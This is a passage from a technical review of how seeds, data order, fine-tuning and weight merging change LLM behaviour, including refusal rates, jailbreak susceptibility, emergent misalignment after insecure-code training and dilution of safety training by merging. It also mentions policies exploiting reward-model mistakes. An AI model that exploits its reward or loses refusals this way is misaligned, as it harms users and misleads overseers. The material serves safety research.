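Over a long run, the effects of random order partly cancel. Sweeney estimates that order effects grow with the square root of the number of windows if the team reshuffles each window independently, but can grow in direct proportion to that number if every window has the same deliberate order. Over 100 windows, the effects would grow by a factor of 10 in the first case and could grow by a factor of 100 in the second.

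### Shuffling alone

Sweeney also tested whether shuffling the data can change which of two mixes does better. One mix was half mathematics and half code, and the other was 70% mathematics and 30% code. Sweeney used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on 25 different shuffles of each mix and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Learning rate | Average difference in loss | Standard deviation from order | Single comparisons with the wrong sign |
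|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest rate, a team that trained once on each mix would pick the better one only slightly more often than by chance. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes 8 shuffles per mix at the lowest rate and about 174 at the highest, according to Sweeney's formula. However, the differences are so small that choosing the wrong mix would hardly matter.

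The order of training examples can affect scores more than which examples are sampled. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) trained translation models on ten subsets of a dataset, with ten shuffles of each. Order accounted for 53% to 90% of the variance in scores with 100 examples per subset and 65% to 94% with 500. All the subsets came from the same pool, so the result doesn't show that order matters more than the choice between very different sources.

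Changing only the order of the training data can produce nearly as much variation as changing both the order and the starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five pretraining runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to reliably distinguish these figures, but the pattern agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that the source of a disturbance hardly affects how much results vary.

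It is unclear whether a data order that works well with one set of starting weights also works well with others. Dodge and colleagues reported that some orders did better than others across starting weights when they fine-tuned BERT, but results from pretraining suggest otherwise. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combines the starting weights and data orders of ten pretraining seeds and measures how well the models generalise after fine-tuning. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02) or how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12). Each combination had only one pretraining run.

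There is little evidence on the effect of shuffling alone in larger models. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports nine runs of a self-training method that differ only in how the data was shuffled, three with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and six with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. All nine beat their baseline's average, so the method's gain didn't depend on a lucky order.

### Mixed and sequential training

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 model for direct answers in two phases, starting its SFT from the checkpoint that had already learned to write out long reasoning. In a trial with the 7B model, this raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. Scores rose by 3.0 to 5.6 points on eight of the tests and hardly changed on the other two. The model still gave short answers with no leftover reasoning, so the later phase set the style of its answers without erasing the skills from the earlier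 one. But the first phase also added about 2.3 million examples, so we can't tell from this trial how much of the gain came from the order and how much from the extra data.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared mixed and sequential training more directly in their Greek project. Their data had two halves of about 59,000 examples each, one with written-out reasoning and one with direct answers. The one-phase recipe mixed the halves in a single pass. The two-phase recipe trained on the reasoning half first, then continued on a mix of both.

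| Recipe | Average score | Empty reasoning when asked to reason | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | 66.1 | 23.6% | 12% |
| Two phases | 64.4 to 69.9 | 0.0% to 1.3% | 33% to 40% |
| Reasoning half only | 73.6 | 0.0% | 2% to 12% |

Neither order is clearly more accurate, since the one-phase score falls within the range of two-phase scores. The clearest difference is that after one mixed pass, the model often left its reasoning empty even when the prompt asked for it, and training on reasoning first almost eliminated this. The two-phase recipe also involves more training, so the order may not be the only cause.

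The two-phase models omitted the requested final line more often, which fits the idea that later data overwrites behavior learned earlier. This evidence is weaker because the omission rate varied from 3% to 41% across three seeds of the reasoning-only recipe.

The advantage of leaving out the direct answers may not hold for other base models. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning-only recipe scored 62.5 and the two-phase recipe 68.1, the reverse of the Qwen result. Each score comes from one run, so chance could explain the reversal.

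In reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues got better results by mixing subjects. Training only on precise instruction following raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval. A mix that also included general chat, mathematics and code reached a similar IFEval score without lowering AlpacaEval. The mixed run earned lower rewards in each subject during training than the single-subject runs, yet did as well or better on the benchmarks, perhaps because the model had less opportunity to exploit the quirks of any one reward. They also report that, in preliminary experiments, training on mathematics first and then on a mix without it did worse than mixing everything from the start, but they give no scores.

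## Refusals, values and other behaviour that benchmarks miss

The BERT studies showed that an underspecified recipe can produce models that are equally accurate but behave differently. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in the refusals and opinions of generative models.

### Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using versions without safety-related questions. They ran each combination with five seeds and scored each model's harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

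Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the seed, but its size is less certain. The earlier example, with scores of 0.73 and 0.82, came from Llama after four passes through Dolly. Random sampling of answers may account for part of this gap. With 440 requests, sampling alone could make the scores of five equally harmful models span up to about 0.05 on average, and Fraser and colleagues singled out this gap as the widest of many.

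Variation between seeds could also hide smaller effects. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, slightly raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team that trained only one model could have concluded that a higher temperature reduced harmfulness.

### Which requests a model refuses

Two models with the same average harmfulness score may refuse different requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models with a billion parameters each. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. They took base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset, and put each one through the SFT and DPO stages of an Ai2 recipe, once with each of two post-training seeds.

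Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts. A model's refusal profile is its share of refusals on each prompt, and the correlation between two profiles measures how far the models refuse the same prompts. Because 20 samples give only a rough estimate of each share, they corrected the correlations for sampling noise. On their main dataset, models from the same pretraining run had an uncorrected correlation of 0.930. With this much noise, a model would correlate with a repeat of its own test at only about 0.94, so the corrected figure is 0.985.

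| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the post-training seed hardly affects which prompts a model refuses, but changing the pretraining seed has a considerable effect. Changing the dataset as well makes little further difference. The effects ranked in this order for all 25 datasets.

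The average refusal rate gives a different picture. The dataset explains 49% of the variance in that average, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. Both results can hold because a correlation ignores the overall level, as an invented example with five prompts shows:

| Model | Refusals on prompts 1 to 5 | Average | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | – |
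| B | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 0% | 40% | 1.0 |
| C | 70%, 90%, 30%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 0.8 |

Model B refuses less often than model A, but both tend to refuse the same prompts. Model C refuses as often as A on average, but tends to refuse different prompts. In the real data, changing the dataset mostly raises or lowers refusals across many prompts together, like the difference between A and B. A new pretraining run does this too, but it also changes which prompts the model tends to refuse.

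The three variance shares are much less precise than the correlations. Their 95% intervals run from 12% to 70% for the dataset, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed, so the dataset may not be the largest influence.

The program that labelled the answers also made many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. It put average compliance at 53%, and a human audit lowered this to 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With these labels, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs, by 0.156 in uncorrected correlation, so labelling errors probably don't explain the main result.

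### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed. The reruns had the same starting weights and data order, but rounding could still differ. After post-training, models from these three runs had a mean correlation of 0.844 on this dataset, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run.

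Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect. Summers and Dinneen found that rounding differences during a long run can change a model's behaviour almost as much as a new seed, and these results extend that finding to refusals. Another team can't recover a model's refusal profile from the published seed and data, so it needs the weights.

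Post-training was much more repeatable, probably because it is shorter and starts from weights that are already trained. Chang and colleagues ran DPO with three seeds from one OLMo 2 1B SFT model and measured refusal rates on seven sets of prompts. The largest gap between seeds was 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the set. Repeating post-training with identical seeds changed the rates by at most 1.6 points.

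### Equal after SFT, different after DPO

Two checkpoints can behave alike on safety tests and then respond differently to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They then ran the same SFT and DPO on all six, with three seeds.

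After SFT, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. DPO on ordinary preference data then lowered the refusal score by 32.2 points in the copy trained last on web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy trained last on safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe drafts, along with criticism of them. The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds, so the post-training seed is unlikely to explain it.

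The safety text helped only when it came last, and the other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. The effect nearly disappeared when the final text was a tiny fraction of all pretraining.

Two differences between this work and the refusal-profile study could explain why the dataset had only a small effect in the latter. Lu and colleagues measured average refusal rates, which depended on the dataset in both studies. They also chose text about the behaviour they were testing, whereas the 25 datasets in the refusal-profile study were general pretraining collections.

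### Political opinions and cognitive biases

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions to which two groups of Americans most often give different answers. For political party, they varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. Their agreement score divides the number of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority by the number that match either party's majority.

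Training usually exaggerated the imbalance in the data. With 60% Democratic answers, for example, SFT gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 0.72. To check how much such results depend on chance, Liu and colleagues repeated five sequences of training stages with three seeds. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, combined over the eleven mixes.

| Training stages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
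|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally reduces sensitivity to the seed. The table supports this when DPO directly follows SFT, since the spread fell for all three models. But when DPO came after GRPO, the spread rose for Llama and OLMo and fell only for Qwen. Lower spread after DPO may also be partly because DPO tends to push scores toward 0 or 1, the ends of the scale, where they have little room to vary.

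The wording of the test could matter more than the seed. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mix usually also reversed. Training had apparently made the models more likely to choose certain option numbers as well as certain opinions.

Models with similar final preferences also differed in how easily those preferences changed. The table covers Llama models that leaned Democratic after two training stages, grouped by how they leaned after the first stage. It gives the share of their Democratic answers that switched to Republican under each of two interventions.

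| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt demands the opposite answer | Second stage's weight change halved |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

A model that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers was very stable when a user pushed back, but weakening its last stage of training brought back many of its Republican answers. A reader could not infer either fact from the agreement score alone.

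Cognitive biases also seem to depend more on the base model than on later training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds. Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

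Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on the knowledge test MMLU. That comparison is weak because the bias scale runs from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1. Still, a bias that was strong with some seeds was almost absent with others, so fine-tuning one model isn't enough to establish that a dataset causes or removes a particular bias.

### Emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each, measuring the difference between training on insecure and secure code on a 10-point alignment scale.

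Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed and seven with neither. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was 2.06 points with one seed and 0.99 with the other, which was not significant. Counting significant results somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency, because a similar effect of 1.02 points was significant for a larger Qwen model. The timing also varied. That Qwen model showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other, so a stopping point that was safe in one run may be too late in another.

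*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict its alignment scores afterwards.

### Changes inside the model

Researchers often study what post-training did to a model by comparing its internal activity before and after. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked how much of that difference would appear in a second training run. They used a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, recorded which features in two layers tend to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They defined the distance between two models as the number of links found in only one of them, divided by the number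 found in either.

| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the base model | Runs outside the normal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022 to 0.026 | 0.044 to 0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0 of 5 |

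The last column counts the runs that are further from the base model than any two runs are from each other. SFT passes this test on both models. DPO is borderline and GRPO fails, even though the GRPO models improved at their task.

Training may still have had a consistent effect despite failing the test. If two runs had changed entirely different links, they would be about twice as far from each other as from the base model. The DPO and GRPO runs were only about as far from each other as from the base, so roughly half of the links that changed in one run also changed in another. The share was about 70% for SFT. Even random disturbances would probably cause some overlap, because links that barely made the top 10,000 are the easiest to displace.

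Chen and colleagues also prove that k runs can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. If training changes the links no more than a rerun does, the base model looks like one more run, and each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out. Four runs can therefore reach 0.2 at best, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all of them passed.

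Differences in measurement hardware nearly led to a false finding. In an earlier version of the analysis, the number of DPO runs outside the spread rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. But some of the graphs were made on a different type of GPU, which alone could shift the links by about as much as a rerun. When all the graphs came from one type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim that the effect grew with training.

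### Testing a single checkpoint

A developer who tests the exact weights it plans to release doesn't need to know how other runs would have turned out. Evaluation noise still matters, and Fraser and colleagues recommend testing every sampling setting that users can choose. The test results apply only to those weights, though. Lu and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to repeat safety tests after each later stage of training, even if the data in that stage has nothing to do with safety.

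Claims about a recipe require more models. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, estimating a dataset's average refusal rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Comparing two datasets using one model each ranked them differently from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The two models' rates would have to differ by about 9.5 points for the difference between datasets to be significant at the 5% level. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the threshold falls to about 5.5 points.

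Extra post-training seeds help less. If the pretraining run and the post-training seed contribute to this error in a ratio of 32 to 19, the threshold would stay at about 7.5 points or higher with one base model per dataset, however many post-training seeds were used.

Most developers fine-tune an existing base model, so variation between pretraining runs affects them only when they change base models. Until then, the requests that one fine-tuned model wrongly answered are a good guide to where the next run of the same recipe will fail, although the overall refusal rate may shift by several percentage points. After developers switch base models, even to one pretrained on the same data, those requests are a much less reliable guide to new failures.

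## Averaging and merging model weights

A team that has fine-tuned several models from the same base doesn't have to pick one and discard the rest. It can average their weights. If θ₁ to θₖ are the weights of k models, the average is

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)/k

Models must have the same architecture for their weights to be averaged. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more computing to run than any of the originals. Researchers call the averaged model a *model soup* and the original models its ingredients.

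### Why an average can beat its ingredients

Near a minimum, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. For a single weight θ with the minimum at θ*,

L(θ) = L(θ*) + (h/2)(θ − θ*)²

where h is the curvature. Suppose each run misses the minimum by a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of s². The expected excess loss of one run (its loss above the minimum) is then hs²/2. The average of k independent errors has a variance of s²/k, so the soup's expected excess loss is

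hs²/(2k)

Averaging therefore divides the loss caused by this scatter by k. Suppose h is 2 and four runs miss the minimum by +3, +1, −2 and +2. Their excess losses are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which average 4.5. The soup misses by 1, so its excess loss is 1, a little under a quarter of that average.

In this example, one of the four runs does as well as the soup. That is much less likely in a model with many weights, because lucky and unlucky weights offset each other within each run. With 100 weights that scatter equally and independently, a run's excess loss is about 100 times the average for one weight, give or take 14. On the same scale, the best of four runs would have an excess loss of about 86, and the soup about 25.

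Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If every run stops a distance b short of the minimum, the soup's excess loss is (h/2)(b² + s²/k), and the b² part remains however many runs are averaged. Runs of one recipe use the same data, so they probably share many errors. The formula describes loss, which benchmark scores don't always follow closely.

The most important assumption behind averaging is that all the runs lie in the same bowl of the loss, so that they are linearly connected. The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)², for example, has two valleys. Models at w = −1 and w = 1 both have a loss of zero, but their average, w = 0, lies on the ridge between them and has a loss of 1. Real networks can have such ridges because two models may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging then mixes unrelated neurons. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that models trained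 from scratch with different seeds are hard to average for this reason, while fine-tuned models can often be averaged because pretraining has already partly fixed what each neuron does.

### Ways to combine models

A *uniform soup* averages every available model with equal weight. A *greedy soup* starts with the model that scores best on a validation set, then tries adding the others in order of their scores. It keeps each one only if the average's validation score doesn't fall. The greedy soup therefore can't do worse than the best single model on the validation set, but it can do worse on new questions.

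Teams can also average several checkpoints from one run, which requires no extra training. Ai2 did this for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at the end of pretraining, in the stage that taught the model to handle long documents. It averaged the last three checkpoints instead of repeating the stage.

To combine models trained for different skills, teams usually work with weight differences. If θ₀ is the base model and vᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is the change that training made to model i, the merged model is

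θ₀ + λ(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

With λ = 1/k, this is the ordinary average. A larger λ keeps more of each skill but moves the model further from the base, where the changes are more likely to interfere. TIES, a popular variant, drops the smallest changes, chooses the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Another variant, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

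### The first soups

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of models from a hyperparameter search instead of keeping only the best one. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with random hyperparameter settings. They tested the resulting models on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and unusual photographs.

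| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

An ensemble runs every model on each image and averages their outputs, so the computation it needs grows with the number of models. The greedy soup came close to the ensemble's accuracy while running only one model. The uniform soup did worse than the best single model on ImageNet because it included some poor runs. Models trained at high learning rates sometimes had a barrier between them, but they were also less accurate, so the greedy procedure tended to leave them out.

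The gains were much larger on the shifted sets, where Jordan also found more variation between runs. But the 72 models differed in their settings as well as seeds. Averaging helped a pair of models more when the angle between their weight changes was larger, and varying the settings made larger angles more likely. A soup of models that differ only in seed may therefore gain less.

Averaging weights produced small gains on text tasks. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and T5, 32 times for each of four classification tasks. The greedy soup of BERT models tied with the best single model on two tasks, beat it by 0.5 points on a third, and beat it by 0.7 points on RTE, where that gain amounts to about two questions.

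In a test with 20 models that differed only in seed, the ensemble's confidence matched its accuracy better than a single model's did, but the soup's did not.

### Soups in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 uses soups mainly in *midtraining*, a short final stage of pretraining that uses better data and lowers the learning rate to zero. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining three times on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, which worked better than averaging the three shorter runs alone.

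They first tried the method on six data mixes, comparing a soup of three runs with the best single run on each. GSM* is a sample of 200 GSM8K problems.

| Mix | MMLU, best run | MMLU, soup | GSM*, best run | GSM*, soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.2 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| B | 61.5 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| C | 62.8 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| D | 63.4 | 63.5 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| E | 62.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 43.0 |
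| F | 63.7 | 63.7 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that soups consistently equalled or beat the best single run. This was true in 23 of their 24 comparisons, which also cover two averages of other benchmarks. In the exception, the soup of mix E solved 35 fewer GSM* problems than the best run, a gap of more than three standard errors. That soup did better on the other three measures, so an average over many benchmarks could have hidden the loss.

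Ai2 later tested the finished OLMo 2 models and their ingredients again, alongside a soup for Olmo 3 32B made from two midtraining runs with different seeds:

| Soup | Mathematics, best run | Mathematics, soup | Question answering, best run | Question answering, soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (3 runs) | 41.4 | 41.7 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B (4 runs) | 51.9 | 53.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2 runs) | 66.8 | 69.7 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

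The two larger models gained 2 to 3 points in mathematics and little in question answering. Early experiments with Olmo 3 7B showed no comparable gain, so Ai2 used a single midtraining run for that model.

### Why supervised fine-tuning gained less

Soups helped less in the SFT stage of Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues averaged models trained with different seeds and compared the best soup with the best single run:

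| Size | Seeds in the best soup | Mean of its ingredients | Best soup | Best single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42 and 123 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| 70B | 123 and 456 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 72.6 |

They kept the single runs. If anything, the comparison favours the soups, because five models can form 26 uniform soups and the highest score in a group is partly luck. The 70B soup is still interesting because it combines the worst run with the best one and scores almost as well as the best, so most of the worst run's shortfall disappeared.

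In the bowl model, averaging two runs should remove half of the loss due to scatter, so doubling the gain from averaging gives a rough estimate of scatter's full effect. The 8B soup scored 0.2 points above the mean of its ingredients, which suggests that scatter lowered each run's score by about 0.4 points. The same reasoning gives about 2.4 points for the 70B model and 7 points for Olmo 3 32B in mathematics. These estimates assume that scores are proportional to loss, and the 8B figure is small enough to be evaluation noise.

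The learning rate may explain part of the difference. OLMo 2 7B had fewer updates in midtraining (about 11,900) than Tülu 3 had in SFT (14,700), but its schedule implies a higher starting learning rate, about 56 millionths compared with a peak of 5 millionths for the 8B Tülu 3 model. Each midtraining run could therefore move further from the shared starting weights, leaving more variation between runs for averaging to remove.

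Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, studied the effect of the learning rate on 2-billion-parameter models. They averaged 15 checkpoints from one pretraining run, either while the rate was constant or after lowering it:

| Tokens (billions) | Constant rate, last checkpoint | Constant rate, average | Lowered rate, last checkpoint | Lowered rate, average |
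|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Averaging at a constant learning rate gained as much as lowering the rate did in the first row, and nearly as much in the second. The two methods probably remove the same noise. At a high rate, the weights keep jumping across the valley, and a team can find the middle by averaging their positions or by taking smaller and smaller steps. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes WSM, a method that merges checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

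The gain from averaging correlated closely with the distance between checkpoints (r = 0.925). Since the learning rate affects both, the correlation alone doesn't prove that distance causes the gain. Curci and colleagues also added random noise to the checkpoints before averaging to increase the distance between them, but this helped only slightly.

The results from Curci and colleagues don't fully explain Ai2's success with midtraining, where the learning rate also falls to zero. They gained little from merging separate runs that had finished with a low rate. Three runs on different data scored between 56.7 and 57.1, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 57.4. Merging may help larger models more, which would fit the Olmo 3 results, or it may help more with mathematics than with the reasoning and common-sense tests that Curci and colleagues used. A fair comparison of midtraining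 and SFT would merge the same number of runs at each stage of one model and use the same benchmarks.

Ai2 continued to merge models after SFT. The final SFT checkpoint of the Olmo 3 reasoning model is a weighted average of checkpoints from two runs with different learning rates.

### Averaging in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed WARM (weight averaged reward models) to make this harder. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained weights, varying the data order and settings, and then averaged their weights. Averaging reduces mistakes that only one of the models makes. But if the preference data is misleading, all the models can learn the same mistake, and averaging doesn't help.

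The group's next method, WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), averages the models that learn from the reward. It has three steps:

1. During training, the penalty for drifting applies to the distance from a running average of the model's own weights, rather than from a fixed starting model.
2. After several separate runs, the team merges the resulting models.
3. The team moves the merged weights part of the way back toward the starting model and uses the result to begin another round.

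WARP achieved more reward for a given amount of drift. This advantage matters less in some later recipes. Ai2, for example, removed the drift penalty for Olmo 3 and reported that training stayed stable.

### Does merging make a recipe more repeatable?

A soup can score higher than the models averaged into it without the recipe being more repeatable. To test repeatability, a team would have to make several soups, each from newly trained runs, and check whether their scores vary less than those of single runs. Midtraining experiments give fairly good evidence that soups score higher, but there is very little evidence about repeatability.

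The bowl model predicts that averaging the weights of k runs reduces the standard deviation of the loss. If the runs scatter around the minimum, the standard deviation falls by a factor of k. If they share an error, they scatter around a point on the slope of the bowl, and the standard deviation falls by a factor of √k. A soup of four runs should therefore have between a quarter and half the standard deviation of single runs.

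Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, prove versions of both results for models with many weights. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on nine subjects, such as algebra, chemistry and code, and tested 10,866 merged models made from different subsets. The mean loss closely followed

a floor + A/(k + b)

where A and b are fitted constants. Merging six of the nine specialists gave over 90% of the total improvement. Benchmark scores were noisier than loss and levelled off sooner, after about three specialists in some tests.

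The variance of the loss also fell roughly in proportion to 1/k, but this is the variance between different subsets of the same nine models, with no retraining. Any two subsets of eight share at least seven models, so their merged models must be similar. For a simple average of numbers, picking eight out of nine gives 1/64 of the variance of picking one, compared with 1/8 for eight independent draws. Part of the fall therefore comes from the small pool, and the experiment can't show how much a second set of training runs would differ from the first.

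Retraining the components before merging them gives a better test. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained LoRA matrices for Qwen3-8B on different sets of preference data, then merged them. It repeated all the training with three seeds and merged each set in two ways. On MuSiQue, a question-answering test, the paper's own merging method scored 38.1, 41.4 and 39.6, and TIES scored 37.8, 40.8 and 38.5. The standard deviation is about 1.6 points for both methods, so merged models can still vary noticeably between seeds. We can't tell whether merging reduced the variation without knowing how much the unmerged models varied.

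The training seed of just one of the models being merged can also affect the result. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merges four specialist versions of a small classifier and measures how much of each specialist's gain survives. It then replaces one specialist with copies trained on two other seeds, keeping the other three fixed. Across the three seeds, the merged models kept 46% to 55% of the gains with plain averaging (λ = 0.25) and 42% to 66% with the full sum of the changes (λ = 1). The wider range at λ = 1 makes sense, because replacing a specialist then moves the merged weights four times as far. However, the uncertainty is large, and the confidence intervals for the three seeds overlap.

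Some papers, such as *CORAM* (2026), use "multi-seed" to mean repeated evaluations of the same merged model. The seeds change only how the model samples its answers. The models being merged stay the same and the merging calculation is deterministic, so the standard deviations of at most 0.18 points measure evaluation noise.

A direct test could train 20 runs of one recipe and divide them into five non-overlapping groups of four, because soups that share runs would look too similar. But with only five soups, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the test could easily miss a halving of the spread.

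Averaging over post-training seeds also doesn't reduce the effect of the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run largely determines which harmful prompts a model refuses. A team can't easily average that effect away, because models from separate pretraining runs usually lie in different valleys of the loss landscape.

### Refusals after a merge

Merging can weaken refusals by diluting the effect of safety training. If only one of four models has had this training, a plain average keeps a quarter of the resulting weight change. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which merging a misaligned model with aligned ones compromised safety. The 2026 paper also describes resistance to jailbreaks after merging as understudied and possibly dependent on the merging method.

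A soup of models from one recipe should be less risky, since all of them have had the same safety training. But one extreme model can still outweigh several moderate ones, because when the models' weights are close together, a soup behaves roughly like an ensemble that averages their raw scores. Suppose three runs each refuse a certain request 88% of the time, which is +2 in log-odds, the scale on which the scores add. If a fourth run almost never refuses and is at −8, the average is −0.5, and the soup refuses only 38% of the time.

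Refusal rates may not change smoothly as weights are combined. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Most of the refusal behaviour transferred with the MLP layers, which process each token separately, rather than with the attention layers. Copying more MLP layers didn't always produce more refusals, and a selected subset worked better than the full set. These experiments replaced whole blocks of weights instead of averaging them, so they are only indirect evidence about soups, but they give a reason to doubt that averaging two models' weights will produce a refusal rate about halfway between theirs.

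The open recipes contain little information about the safety of merged models. The Tülu 3 comparison gives each soup a single average of 12 parts, only one of which is safety. A six-point fall in the safety score would lower that average by half a point, which gains elsewhere could easily hide. A team therefore needs to repeat its safety tests on the soup even if every ingredient has passed them.

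## Choosing among runs and checkpoints

A team can train several models, save checkpoints along the way, score them all and release the best one instead of averaging its runs. Lambert recommends running several seeds on the best settings to allow this choice, but warns that the chosen model may have scored highest because of evaluation noise.

### How much the best run gains

Suppose a single run scores below v with probability F(v). The best of n independent runs scores below v only if all of them do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best run is

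μ + eσ

where e depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs | e | Expected gain in points if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
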